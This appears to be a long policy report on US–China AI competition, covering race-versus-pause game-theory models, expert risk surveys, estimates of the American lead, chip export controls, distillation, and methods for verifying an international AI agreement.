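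Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be for a moratorium on superintelligence to serve a state's own interest. In their model, two states choose whether to race or pause, and the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins. Because a pausing state can still win, "pause" here is closer to slow, careful development than to a permanent ban.

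A safe win is worth 1 to a state, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W* and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. *W* is the winner's advantage, and when it equals 1 the winner takes everything. σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The larger σ is, the less a lead or a burst of speed improves a state's chance of winning.

For two equally advanced states, a joint pause is stable if *C* is at least *W*(1 − exp(−*k*))/(2(1 − *s*)) − 1. Here *s*, the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, is 0.85, and *k* is (1 − *s*)/σ. The table gives results for several cases.

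| Case | *C* above which a joint pause is stable | *C* above which a state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, with more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The same as the first case, with a smaller prize (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| One state clearly ahead, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 1.4 for the leader, 16.4 for the laggard |

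In the first case, both states race if *C*, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe win, is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they may either race or pause, depending on how far they trust each other. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. A government that thought superintelligence might kill everyone could easily put *C* above 8.9.

The last row is for a leader that has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. When *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, this leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. A larger lead makes the leader more willing to hold back but the laggard less willing, because the laggard is unlikely to win without taking risks. Amodei expects a larger American lead to have the opposite effect on Beijing. The model leaves out threats and payments, and he could reply that a leader with more chips has more of both to use.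 Without them, a larger lead makes an agreement harder to reach in this model.

The conclusion also depends on the assumed risk of 15 per cent, which is a judgement based on surveys. In one survey of some 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance. If the risk from racing were 5 per cent and the states were equal, a joint pause would be stable only if *C* were above about 2.9.

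Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates but think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear a loss of control. Most of their evidence consists of open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes from 2023 to 2025. It shows that concern spread, but not that the leaders who would have to order a moratorium now put a higher value on *C*. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, which suggests that he does not. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which wants such a moratorium.

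### What the models leave out

All these calculations assume that the rivals agree on the danger, but real companies and governments do not. In the Fudenberg and Koh example, if one firm thinks the hazard is 0.05 and the other thinks it is 0.15, the less worried firm's choice leads both to race. It races even if it expects its rival to pace. The other firm would prefer to pace, but 0.15 is below the upper cutoff of 0.25, so it races too once it realises that its rival won't stop. Shared research on how dangerous the models are could therefore help cooperation as much as a promise to slow down.

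The models also represent each country as one decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president has to think about the next election, and so may choose a policy that brings benefits in two years over one that brings them in ten. A government may also depend on companies that profit from speed, or on voters who fear for their jobs. These pressures can lead a country to race when holding back would serve it better in the long term, or to hold back against its leaders' wishes.

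Most of the models have only two players. Roussel and colleagues justify this on the grounds that few countries have the necessary computing power and talent, but they expect that more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, and warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. If each developer independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous step to be safe, the chance that at least one takes it is 19 per cent with two developers and 41 per cent with five. However, few of those 72 programmes could afford to train a frontier model today, and Fudenberg and Koh show that their result about firms that see each other stop holds for any number of firms.

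Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is much more pessimistic. He argues that AI development traps its many players because each always does better by racing and nobody can enforce restraint. His evidence includes the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on such weapons. The war is good evidence that states escalate when the harm falls mainly on the enemy, but it is little evidence of how they would handle a shared danger such as an uncontrolled superintelligence, which would also harm its maker. Dasdan describes his paper, which he wrote with the help of AI, as preliminary.

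Some harms from AI are not shared in that way. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a developer that skips safety work as moving faster and saving money but bearing the resulting risk alone. The July attack hit a bystander, Hugging Face. Harm to bystanders gives developers less reason to hold back than the harms in any of these models, unless the law makes developers pay for it.

### How experts rate the danger of competition

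The models show how rivals would behave at a given level of risk, but not how large the risk is. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated the severity of the risks in their own field over the five years to late 2030.

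One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that companies or states in an AI race rush out systems that are unsafe or prone to error. Experts rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5 on average, tying it for the highest rating with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, they estimated a 16.6 per cent chance (95 per cent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6) that competition would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. The estimate fell to 7 per cent if organisations and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks of AI.

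The reduction for competition was one of the largest for any of the 24 risks. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by about as many points but remained at 12 per cent. The experts may think that competition is relatively easy to restrain. But they had to imagine what efforts governments and organisations would make, and the second scenario assumes that those efforts are made, so it can't show whether rivals would agree to make them.

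Saeri and colleagues say the figures summarise expert belief, not measured frequencies. They define catastrophe broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm. Forecasters in tournaments that used a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, gave estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis.

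A 16.6 per cent chance over five years corresponds to a constant yearly hazard of about 0.036. The firms in the worked example would race at that level, because it is well below the cutoff of 0.1. The comparison is rough, since the example's profit figures are invented and many of the catastrophes in the survey would not put AI companies out of business. But Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-management frameworks would treat even a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. A danger far greater than the public would accept can therefore fail to make profit-seeking companies slow down on their own.

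## How large the American lead is and what China is aiming at

The coalition-first and primacy strategies both assume that the United States is ahead of China in AI and can stay ahead, and that China would use any American delay to overtake it. If the lead is only two months, the United States can hardly slow down without losing it. The United States has much more freedom to slow down if the lead is closer to a year, or if China isn't trying to build superintelligence.

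### Estimates of the lead

Researchers usually measure the lead by asking how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with an index that gives each model a single score for overall capability. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 144.6 when it came out on 1 December 2025. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April that year, scored 146.8, so DeepSeek's model was at least seven and a half months behind.

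The UK's AI Security Institute compares Chinese open-weight models with the best closed ones, NDTV reports. Stanford's AI Index compares the top models' scores, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* draws on dozens of tests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from estimates like Epoch's and adds two months for models that American companies have built but not released. The lowest figures come from an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, which gives no method, and from a forum exchange, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, which compares one model from each country.

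| Date | Source | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models on its index | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Most of 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, via NDTV | Open-weight and closed models | 6 to 10 months |
| Mid-2026 | UK AI Security Institute, via NDTV | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models | 4 to 7 months |
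| From January 2026 | Epoch AI | The best open-weight and closed models from any country | 4 months on average |
| April 2026 | Stanford, via Caixin Global | Scores of the top models | 2.7 per cent |
| Spring 2026 | *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* | Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 2 months, or about 6 counting unreleased models |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Frontier systems | At least several months |
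| 2026 | The Cipher Brief | Frontier models | 2 to 3 months |
| Late 2026 | 80,000 Hours | Results on dozens of tests | 6.5 months |
| Late 2026 | ChinaTalk | Released models, plus an allowance for unreleased ones | 8 to 9 months |

Anthropic cites misuse tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which DeepSeek did poorly. The results show that a model can be close to the frontier in ability but much further behind in safety.

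### Why the estimates differ

The largest disagreement is about unreleased models. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so the gap between public models looked like less than two months. But Anthropic already had its much stronger Mythos model in February. ChinaTalk says American companies often keep their most capable models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

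Comparisons of open-weight models leave out closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and so can make China look further behind than it is. They can also understate the gap. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, thinks it may be widening. According to Stellar Moments' summary of his remarks, he said Chinese companies mostly compare their models with other open ones, a way to "make ourselves feel good" while the best American models stay closed.

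Test scores may also be a poor guide to real use. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding software flaws, against 83.8 per cent for Mythos 5. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* notes that this was only one measure of hacking ability and that nobody had independently verified it. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, argues in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that a lead depends on the user and the task. A company that needs to run a strong model on its own computers without the developer's permission may have only Chinese models to choose from.

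The measured gap also depends on the date, because companies release models in jumps. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by September. On Epoch's scores, Alibaba's Qwen3 reached 145.3 in July 2025, and the later Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 did no better, while the top American score rose from 147.4 to 154.0 over the same months.

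Nearly all these estimates are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, the time China will need to match today's best American model. If the next improvement needs chips that China lacks, a model seven months behind by the backward-looking measure could take a year to catch up. A government deciding whether to slow down needs the forward-looking figure, which is harder to estimate.

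The best evidence from 2026 fits an American lead of four to seven months in released models. Counting unreleased models probably adds about two months to that lead. The Cipher Brief's estimate is hard to reconcile with this unless it refers to a moment just after a strong Chinese release.

American officials have been less precise. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in December 2023 that the United States was "a couple years ahead", as Dohmen recalls in *Assessing China’s AI development and forecasting its future tech priorities* (2024). That is well above the longest gap Epoch has measured. David Sacks later put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", while Bessent describes China as "trailing substantially" in a clip played by Hass, in *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*

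### How chip controls are meant to preserve the lead

The controls restrict finished AI chips, the machines that make them and the fast memory they need. Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have kept ASML from selling China its most advanced lithography machines. Chinese factories therefore print advanced chips with older machines, which need several passes for each layer and produce more defective chips. American rules have also blocked sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024. 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips this year contain Chinese-made memory. The rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

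Estimates of the resulting American advantage range from 4:1 to about 50:1 because they measure different things. The lowest comes from AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which compares what companies spend on chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* compares the two countries' total computing power.

| What the estimate compares | American advantage | Source |
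|---|---|---|
| Companies' spending on AI chips in 2025 | 4 to 1 | AI Futures Project |
| Total AI computing power in late 2025 | 10 to 1 | Astral Codex Ten |
| Computing available to each country's AI sector if controls become stricter | 11 to 1 | A study cited by Anthropic |
| Computing available to the top laboratories, including rented chips | 16 to 1 | IFP, via ChinaTalk |
| Computing power of the chips Nvidia and Huawei produce in 2026 | 25 to 1 | An analysis cited by Anthropic |
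| The same in 2027 | 50 to 1 | An analysis cited by Anthropic |
| AI computing power each country produces | 50 to 1 | 80,000 Hours |

Anthropic's figures are forecasts. The comparison of Huawei with Nvidia comes from an analysis of the two companies' product plans, which estimates that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. That percentage could fall even if Huawei's output grew, as long as Nvidia's grew faster. The comparison leaves out Cambricon, which plans to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but it also leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips. The 11-to-1 figure assumes that Washington will tighten the controls now in force.

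China uses far more computing power than it produces. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's computing power by the end of 2027. If the United States produces 50 units for each Chinese unit, and Chinese companies obtain 2 of the 50, China has 3 units and the United States has 48. A 50-to-1 advantage in production can therefore become 16 to 1 in use, though this is only a rough check because the estimates are for different dates.

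IFP estimates that a 16-to-1 advantage should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling adds the same amount of time, each adds about 3.25 months. An advantage of *R* to 1 then produces a lead of about 3.25 × log<sub>2</sub>(*R*) months.

By this rule, the 11-to-1 advantage gives a lead of about 11 months, slightly less than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic wants. If China had only its own chips and the advantage rose to 50 to 1, the lead would be about 18 months. Both figures assume that China gains nothing by copying American models. Anthropic's target therefore looks achievable only if Washington stops most of the copying and most of the leaks in chip controls, or if models doing AI research make the compute advantage matter more.

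The controls may also explain less of the lead than their supporters suggest. AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make computing 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, which also spend a quarter as much as American ones. By the same rule, the higher price accounts for about 2 months of the lead and the difference in spending for 6.5 months. But the controls probably cause some of the difference in spending, since companies spend less when they can't buy the chips they want.

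### Smuggled, rented and licensed chips

Chinese companies obtain American chips both legally and illegally. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. In another case, smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Chinese companies also legally bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI this year, because the cards fall just below the limits in the export rules.

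Renting is the largest channel, according to 80,000 Hours. Tencent has a deal to rent advanced chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives of training data in each suitcase, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

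These leaks show that the controls are incomplete, but enforcement may still be useful. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the country began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Rented chips are also easier to cut off than smuggled ones, because Washington can pressure the company that owns the data centre.

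Although the US has licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying the chips in order to protect its own industry. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, argues that selling more chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Beijing's reluctance suggests that it also sees this risk of dependence and will accept slower progress for a while to avoid it.

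### How much Chinese companies gain from copying

IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months China should lose by having less computing power. By the rule above, this helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would. IFP bases the estimate partly on DeepSeek's own distillation experiments, and ChinaTalk calls the available evidence scarce.

ChinaTalk thinks the full benefit of following is somewhat larger. It compares Chinese companies to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. The companies can wait for expensive training data to become cheap and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. But someone has to make the discovery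 first, so copying helps a company catch up more than it helps it overtake.

Chinese companies query American models on a very large scale. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of exchanging more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. In April, a House committee unanimously passed a bill to identify and punish copying through such queries (CNAS 2026).

The number of messages doesn't measure how much the copier learned. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says the benefits vary greatly by ability, and that developers mostly use distillation for harmless work such as cleaning up data they already have. Webster, like Chan, sees genuine innovation in Chinese models. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique that American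 companies now describe as theft.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent labs distill because they lack data, while large technology companies have plenty and need distillation much less. It noted that Anthropic had not caught any large company distilling. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of doing so, which weakens that part of the argument.

New defences against distillation may help settle the question. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If IFP is right about distillation and the defences hold, Chinese models should fall further behind over the next year. If the gap doesn't widen despite working defences, distillation probably mattered less than IFP thinks.

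The defences against copying are weakest in programming. A customer has to see the code a model writes and the commands it runs, and a Chinese company can test that code and train on whatever works. Resellers provide access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Better programming models could help Chinese companies automate their own AI research, so copying may continue where it shortens the American lead most.

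### Whether controls make China self-reliant

Chan traces China's faster push for its own chips to both the Biden administration's controls and the first Trump administration, which stopped Huawei from using the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls. Chinese manufacturers aim to increase advanced production from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a year within one or two years. A wafer is a silicon disc that is cut into many chips. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of a type of lithography machine that ASML is not allowed to sell to China, though commercial use is probably years away.

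Some Chinese chips were already good value. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calculates that Huawei's 910B chip offered a third of the computing performance of Nvidia's H100 for a third of the price. China's main difficulty is making enough chips and enough memory to go with them.

Anthropic is right that China wanted its own chip industry before the controls, and the H200 decision suggests that Beijing would keep building it even if Washington lifted them. But the controls gave Chinese AI companies, which might have preferred Nvidia, a reason to work with Huawei and Cambricon. They have probably made China's chip industry grow faster while leaving its AI companies short of chips for now. Astral Codex Ten says China expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production. If powerful AI arrives well before then, the controls will probably have helped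 the United States more than they harmed it.

### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

China's public plans, including AI Plus, describe an economic programme. Beijing wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) lists its targets for that year as a $100 billion AI industry and more than $1 trillion of added value in other industries. *Embodied AI* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025) reports that Beijing expects true dominance to come from AI that can act in the physical world, such as robots. Such AI is one of the main targets of a new $138 billion state venture fund. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) adds that China is concentrating on cheap open-weight models that it can export, and is centralising decisions about where to build data centres.

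According to Just Security, American intelligence agencies concluded in 2025 that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. That goal is compatible with China's public plans, because a country could gain that influence by selling useful AI everywhere without building superintelligence.

Official plans are good evidence of what local officials and state funds will try to do, but weak evidence about secret work. They may also make China look more advanced than it is, since a target for 2030 only shows what Beijing wants to achieve.

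DeepSeek's and Alibaba's talk of AGI may be sincere, but it also attracts researchers and investors, and it doesn't commit the government to anything. In StationLM's summary of the podcast *Your Undivided Attention*, two guests warn against treating the companies and the government as one. Matt Sheehan says the biggest misconception is that Xi personally dictates AI policy, and Selina Xu thinks the companies mainly want profit.

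Spending is better evidence of China's aims than speeches because it is costly, but it is hard to interpret. American companies plan to spend many times more than Chinese ones. China could be spending less because it doesn't want superintelligence, or because it can't buy the chips or raise the money. Its support for efficient models and robots is also ambiguous, because a government that badly wanted superintelligence but had few chips would encourage them too. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's approach to both policy and a lack of resources, so the approach alone can't show what Beijing would do with more chips.

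How China uses the chips it has is better evidence of its aims. A speaker on the same podcast says a government with 5 million advanced chips that wanted a Manhattan Project would not tell officials all over the country to deploy AI. RAND also finds that the state allocates chips inefficiently among companies, whereas a crash programme would put them in one place. Beijing's advice to hold off buying the H200 is stronger evidence still, because buying it would have given China more computing power immediately. Beijing may only be expecting a long race, and Chinese companies can rent better chips abroad. But a government that expected superintelligence within two or three years and was determined to build it first would be unlikely to give that advice.

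Astral Codex Ten calls China's plan "fast follow". China would accept a lag of one or two years in models, copy what it could and try to win by putting AI into factories, drones and weapons sooner. If Chinese leaders believed in superintelligence, the article argues, they wouldn't be so relaxed about the lag. The evidence so far fits this description better than a sprint, though Beijing could change course. Signs of a change would include moving chips and researchers into a single project and ending the release of strong open-weight models. Anthropic says Chinese companies have already begun to keep their best models closed, but the companies have a commercial reason to do so, since free models earn little.

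China's intentions matter most to the argument that the United States must reach superintelligence first. They matter less to concerns about cyberattacks or surveillance, because a country six months behind still gains the ability to carry out both. Anthropic notes that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

### Whether any lead would feel large enough

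Many people in Washington say they would feel more comfortable slowing down if the United States were further ahead. Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, asked several of them how far ahead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. She thinks American policy is based on the assumption that a larger lead is always better. She concludes that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

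Qian thinks the problem is psychological. Tests keep showing China months behind, yet Americans keep hearing that it is catching up because people point to some other Chinese strength, such as talent, electricity, data, free models, commercial success or the spread of AI through the economy. Qian argues that people mistake ambitions for achievements and isolated examples for the general picture. For instance, they cite well-known researchers who returned to China, but Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of what American ones do, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. She says China's real strengths would rarely change who leads at the frontier during a limited slowdown.

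Her evidence that no lead will ever be enough comes mainly from conversations and the direction of American policy. An administration could prove her wrong by stating in advance how large a lead would be enough, then slowing down once it had that lead. None has done so, and the American lead has not made Trump any more willing to accept limits.

The best reply is ChinaTalk's argument that the United States can slow down without first agreeing on how large a lead it needs. Chinese companies depend on following American ones, so they would slow down too. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of newer models to learn from. This would not slow research inside American companies, so it is weaker than pacing, but they should keep their lead.

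A limit on American computing power would reduce the lead more, though perhaps less than people expect. If American laboratories gave up half of their computing power, their advantage would fall from 16-fold to eightfold, and the lead due to computing power would eventually fall from 13 months to just under 10. The United States would still be ahead, but its actual lead would shrink from 6.5 months to about 5 if copying still recovered half of the lead due to computing power, or to a little over 3 if copying still recovered 6.5 months.

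This is a better reply to the strategic objection to slowing down than to Qian, because officials who distrust the tests that show China behind have just as much reason to distrust an estimate of how much China depends on copying. But a small first step, such as a release delay, would let them see how the gap changed before they risked more.

The United States has overestimated a rival in this way before. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, a US National Intelligence Estimate that drew on satellite photographs put the number of Soviet launchers at only 10 to 25, and the United States turned out to be ahead. The investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025 AI's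 "Sputnik moment", and Qian thinks many Americans are still in shock from it.

Analysts could count missile launchers in satellite images, but they can't detect an unreleased AI model that way. American intelligence has also underestimated a rival's progress. In 1949, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb several years earlier than the CIA had thought likely.

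## How an agreement could be checked and enforced

The United States and China could both want to limit AI and still refuse to sign an agreement, because neither could tell whether the other was keeping it. Nuclear negotiators faced the same problem in 1946. They needed about forty years to reach a treaty that let American and Soviet inspectors into each other's missile sites.

### What made nuclear agreements checkable

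In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under it, an international authority would own or manage the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. The officials and scientists who devised the idea doubted that inspectors could catch a government taking small amounts of uranium from its own plants. If no government were allowed to own such a plant, inspectors could prove cheating just by finding one that a government owned.

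The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up only once the controls were working, while the Soviets wanted it to destroy them first. Baruch also insisted that no country be able to veto the punishment of a violator, and by then Stalin was already building a bomb. Chinese officials could object, as the Soviets did, to an AI agreement that preserved the American lead until inspections were in place.

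Later agreements were easier to check because they covered less. The test-ban treaty of 1963 left out underground explosions because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow. In 1972 they limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, and promised not to hide them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of missiles, so any that remained after the deadline was a violation. Each country also let the other station inspectors outside one of its missile factories. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2025) credits new ways of verifying missiles with making that treaty possible.

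The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants in countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. Its inspectors measure nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the work it had declared. The agency then drew up a protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. But detecting a violation doesn't always save an agreement. The United States accused Russia of building a missile that the INF Treaty banned, Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

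Uranium plants, missiles and advanced chips are all hard to build. The plants and missiles are also easy to recognise, but a forbidden computation looks much like a permitted one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, whereas inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace of what the chips had computed.

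### What each method can detect

Inspectors would have to check that declared data centres were obeying the rules and that no undeclared ones existed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six largely independent ways to do this. The table combines some of them and adds chip tracking and site inspections.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Secrets it exposes | Maturity |
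|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | New chips that leave the legal supply chain | Chips sold before tracking began | Who owns chips, and where | Possible now, while few firms make advanced chips |
| Inspecting data centres | Missing or extra chips, hidden rooms, unexplained power use | What the chips compute | The location, layout and security of each site | Close to existing nuclear inspections |
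| Devices attached to chips | Computing that doesn't match the operator's declaration | Small discrepancies | Few, if the analysis stays confidential | In development |
| Features inside chips | Forbidden computing, in the greatest detail | Older chips and hacked ones | Few, if the features are secure | Partly available, but not secure enough |
| Intelligence gathering | Large sites, purchases and sometimes secret plans | Small or well-guarded projects | Anything the spies can reach | In use now |
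| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Small, loyal or frightened teams | Whatever staff reveal | Could start quickly |

Tracking new chips is feasible because they depend on a handful of suppliers, including ASML, TSMC and three makers of high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), who consider only the technical side in *How to Catch a GPU*, think governments could follow every new chip to a monitored data centre and, in the worst case, halt production. Huawei relies increasingly on Chinese factories, so Beijing would have to admit inspectors there too. Chips already sold are harder to track. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has identified the data centres housing just 15 per cent of them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a closer search would still leave roughly a million chips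 unaccounted for.

In a declared data centre, inspectors could count chips by their identifiers and compare the site's power use with what those chips should need. MIRI's catalogue of methods, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), calls this "power accounting". MIRI's draft moratorium, by Scher and colleagues, would also require operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Switching chips off is crude but needs little new technology. Military data centres are harder to inspect, because an inspector who knows a site's location could reveal it to an attacker. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres in containers, which inspectors could check and monitor while the owner kept their location secret.

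If an agreement allows some AI work to continue, inspectors have to check the computing without learning the developer's secrets. In a method described by Harack and colleagues, equipment in the data centre produces a short code for each file, called a "commitment". The code doesn't reveal the file's contents, but it will no longer match if they are changed. The developer later sends the encrypted files to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and inspected. Computers there check that the files match the codes, test whether the work followed the rules and release only the verdict.

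The codes could come from devices in the network or from the AI chips themselves. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious because the most thorough network devices would require manufacturers to redesign hardware close to the chips, and precise measurement might take one sensor per chip, or millions in total.

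Features inside the chips could go further by signing a record of each job, or by preventing a chip from running unless its owner renewed a licence. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced some of the necessary security features. But the United States and China would each have to trust chips designed by the other country's companies. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of such features in 2024, and engineers often can't repair a flaw in finished hardware. A government could also disable another country's chips by withholding licences, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

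Spies and satellites can watch a country without its permission, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But a government may be unable to prove its accusation without exposing its sources. Secret research is especially hard to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips. It suggests sting operations to catch researchers willing to join a covert project and chip owners willing to supply one.

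Larger projects are more likely to produce a whistleblower. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94 per cent. With 30 people, it would be 26 per cent. The real chances are probably lower, because a government would choose loyal staff and watch them, and a Chinese employee who spoke to foreign inspectors could expect severe punishment. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors meet staff regularly in person and offer rewards for reports. Embedded evaluators could notice some of the same violations, but Beijing would want inspectors it had helped to choose.

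In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. They expected rules for AI in weapons to remain hard to verify even then. One such rule is the understanding Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, that people should always be involved in military decisions.

### How much hardware a cheater would have to hide

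A frontier training run that used 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days would take 9 million chip-days. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power use of a large site at about 1 kilowatt per chip. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates 1.5 kilowatts once servers and network equipment are included. At those rates, the run would draw 100 to 150 megawatts (MW). A cheater who spread the same work over a year would need about 24,700 chips and 25 to 37 MW.

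Those 24,700 chips are about 0.12 per cent of the world's stock, so even a register covering 99.8 per cent of chips could miss them all. The million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think would remain unaccounted for could fill 40 such sites. Counting chips alone therefore can't rule out a secret run.

The power use is easier to notice. A site above about 10 MW usually has cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of its size. In one test of satellite images, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to visit. But a cheater could disguise the site as another business, such as a cryptocurrency mine. The 137 mines that the US government has identified average 75 MW, so a secret site of 25 to 37 MW could pass for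 a small one until somebody went inside.

The cheater could also divide the chips among 25 buildings, each drawing 1 to 1.5 MW. Sites of that size can use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals and hotels. Harack and colleagues assume, to be on the safe side, that developers will be able to train a model across many sites with little loss of efficiency. Dividing the chips would hide the power use but involve more suppliers and staff, any of whom might reveal the cheating.

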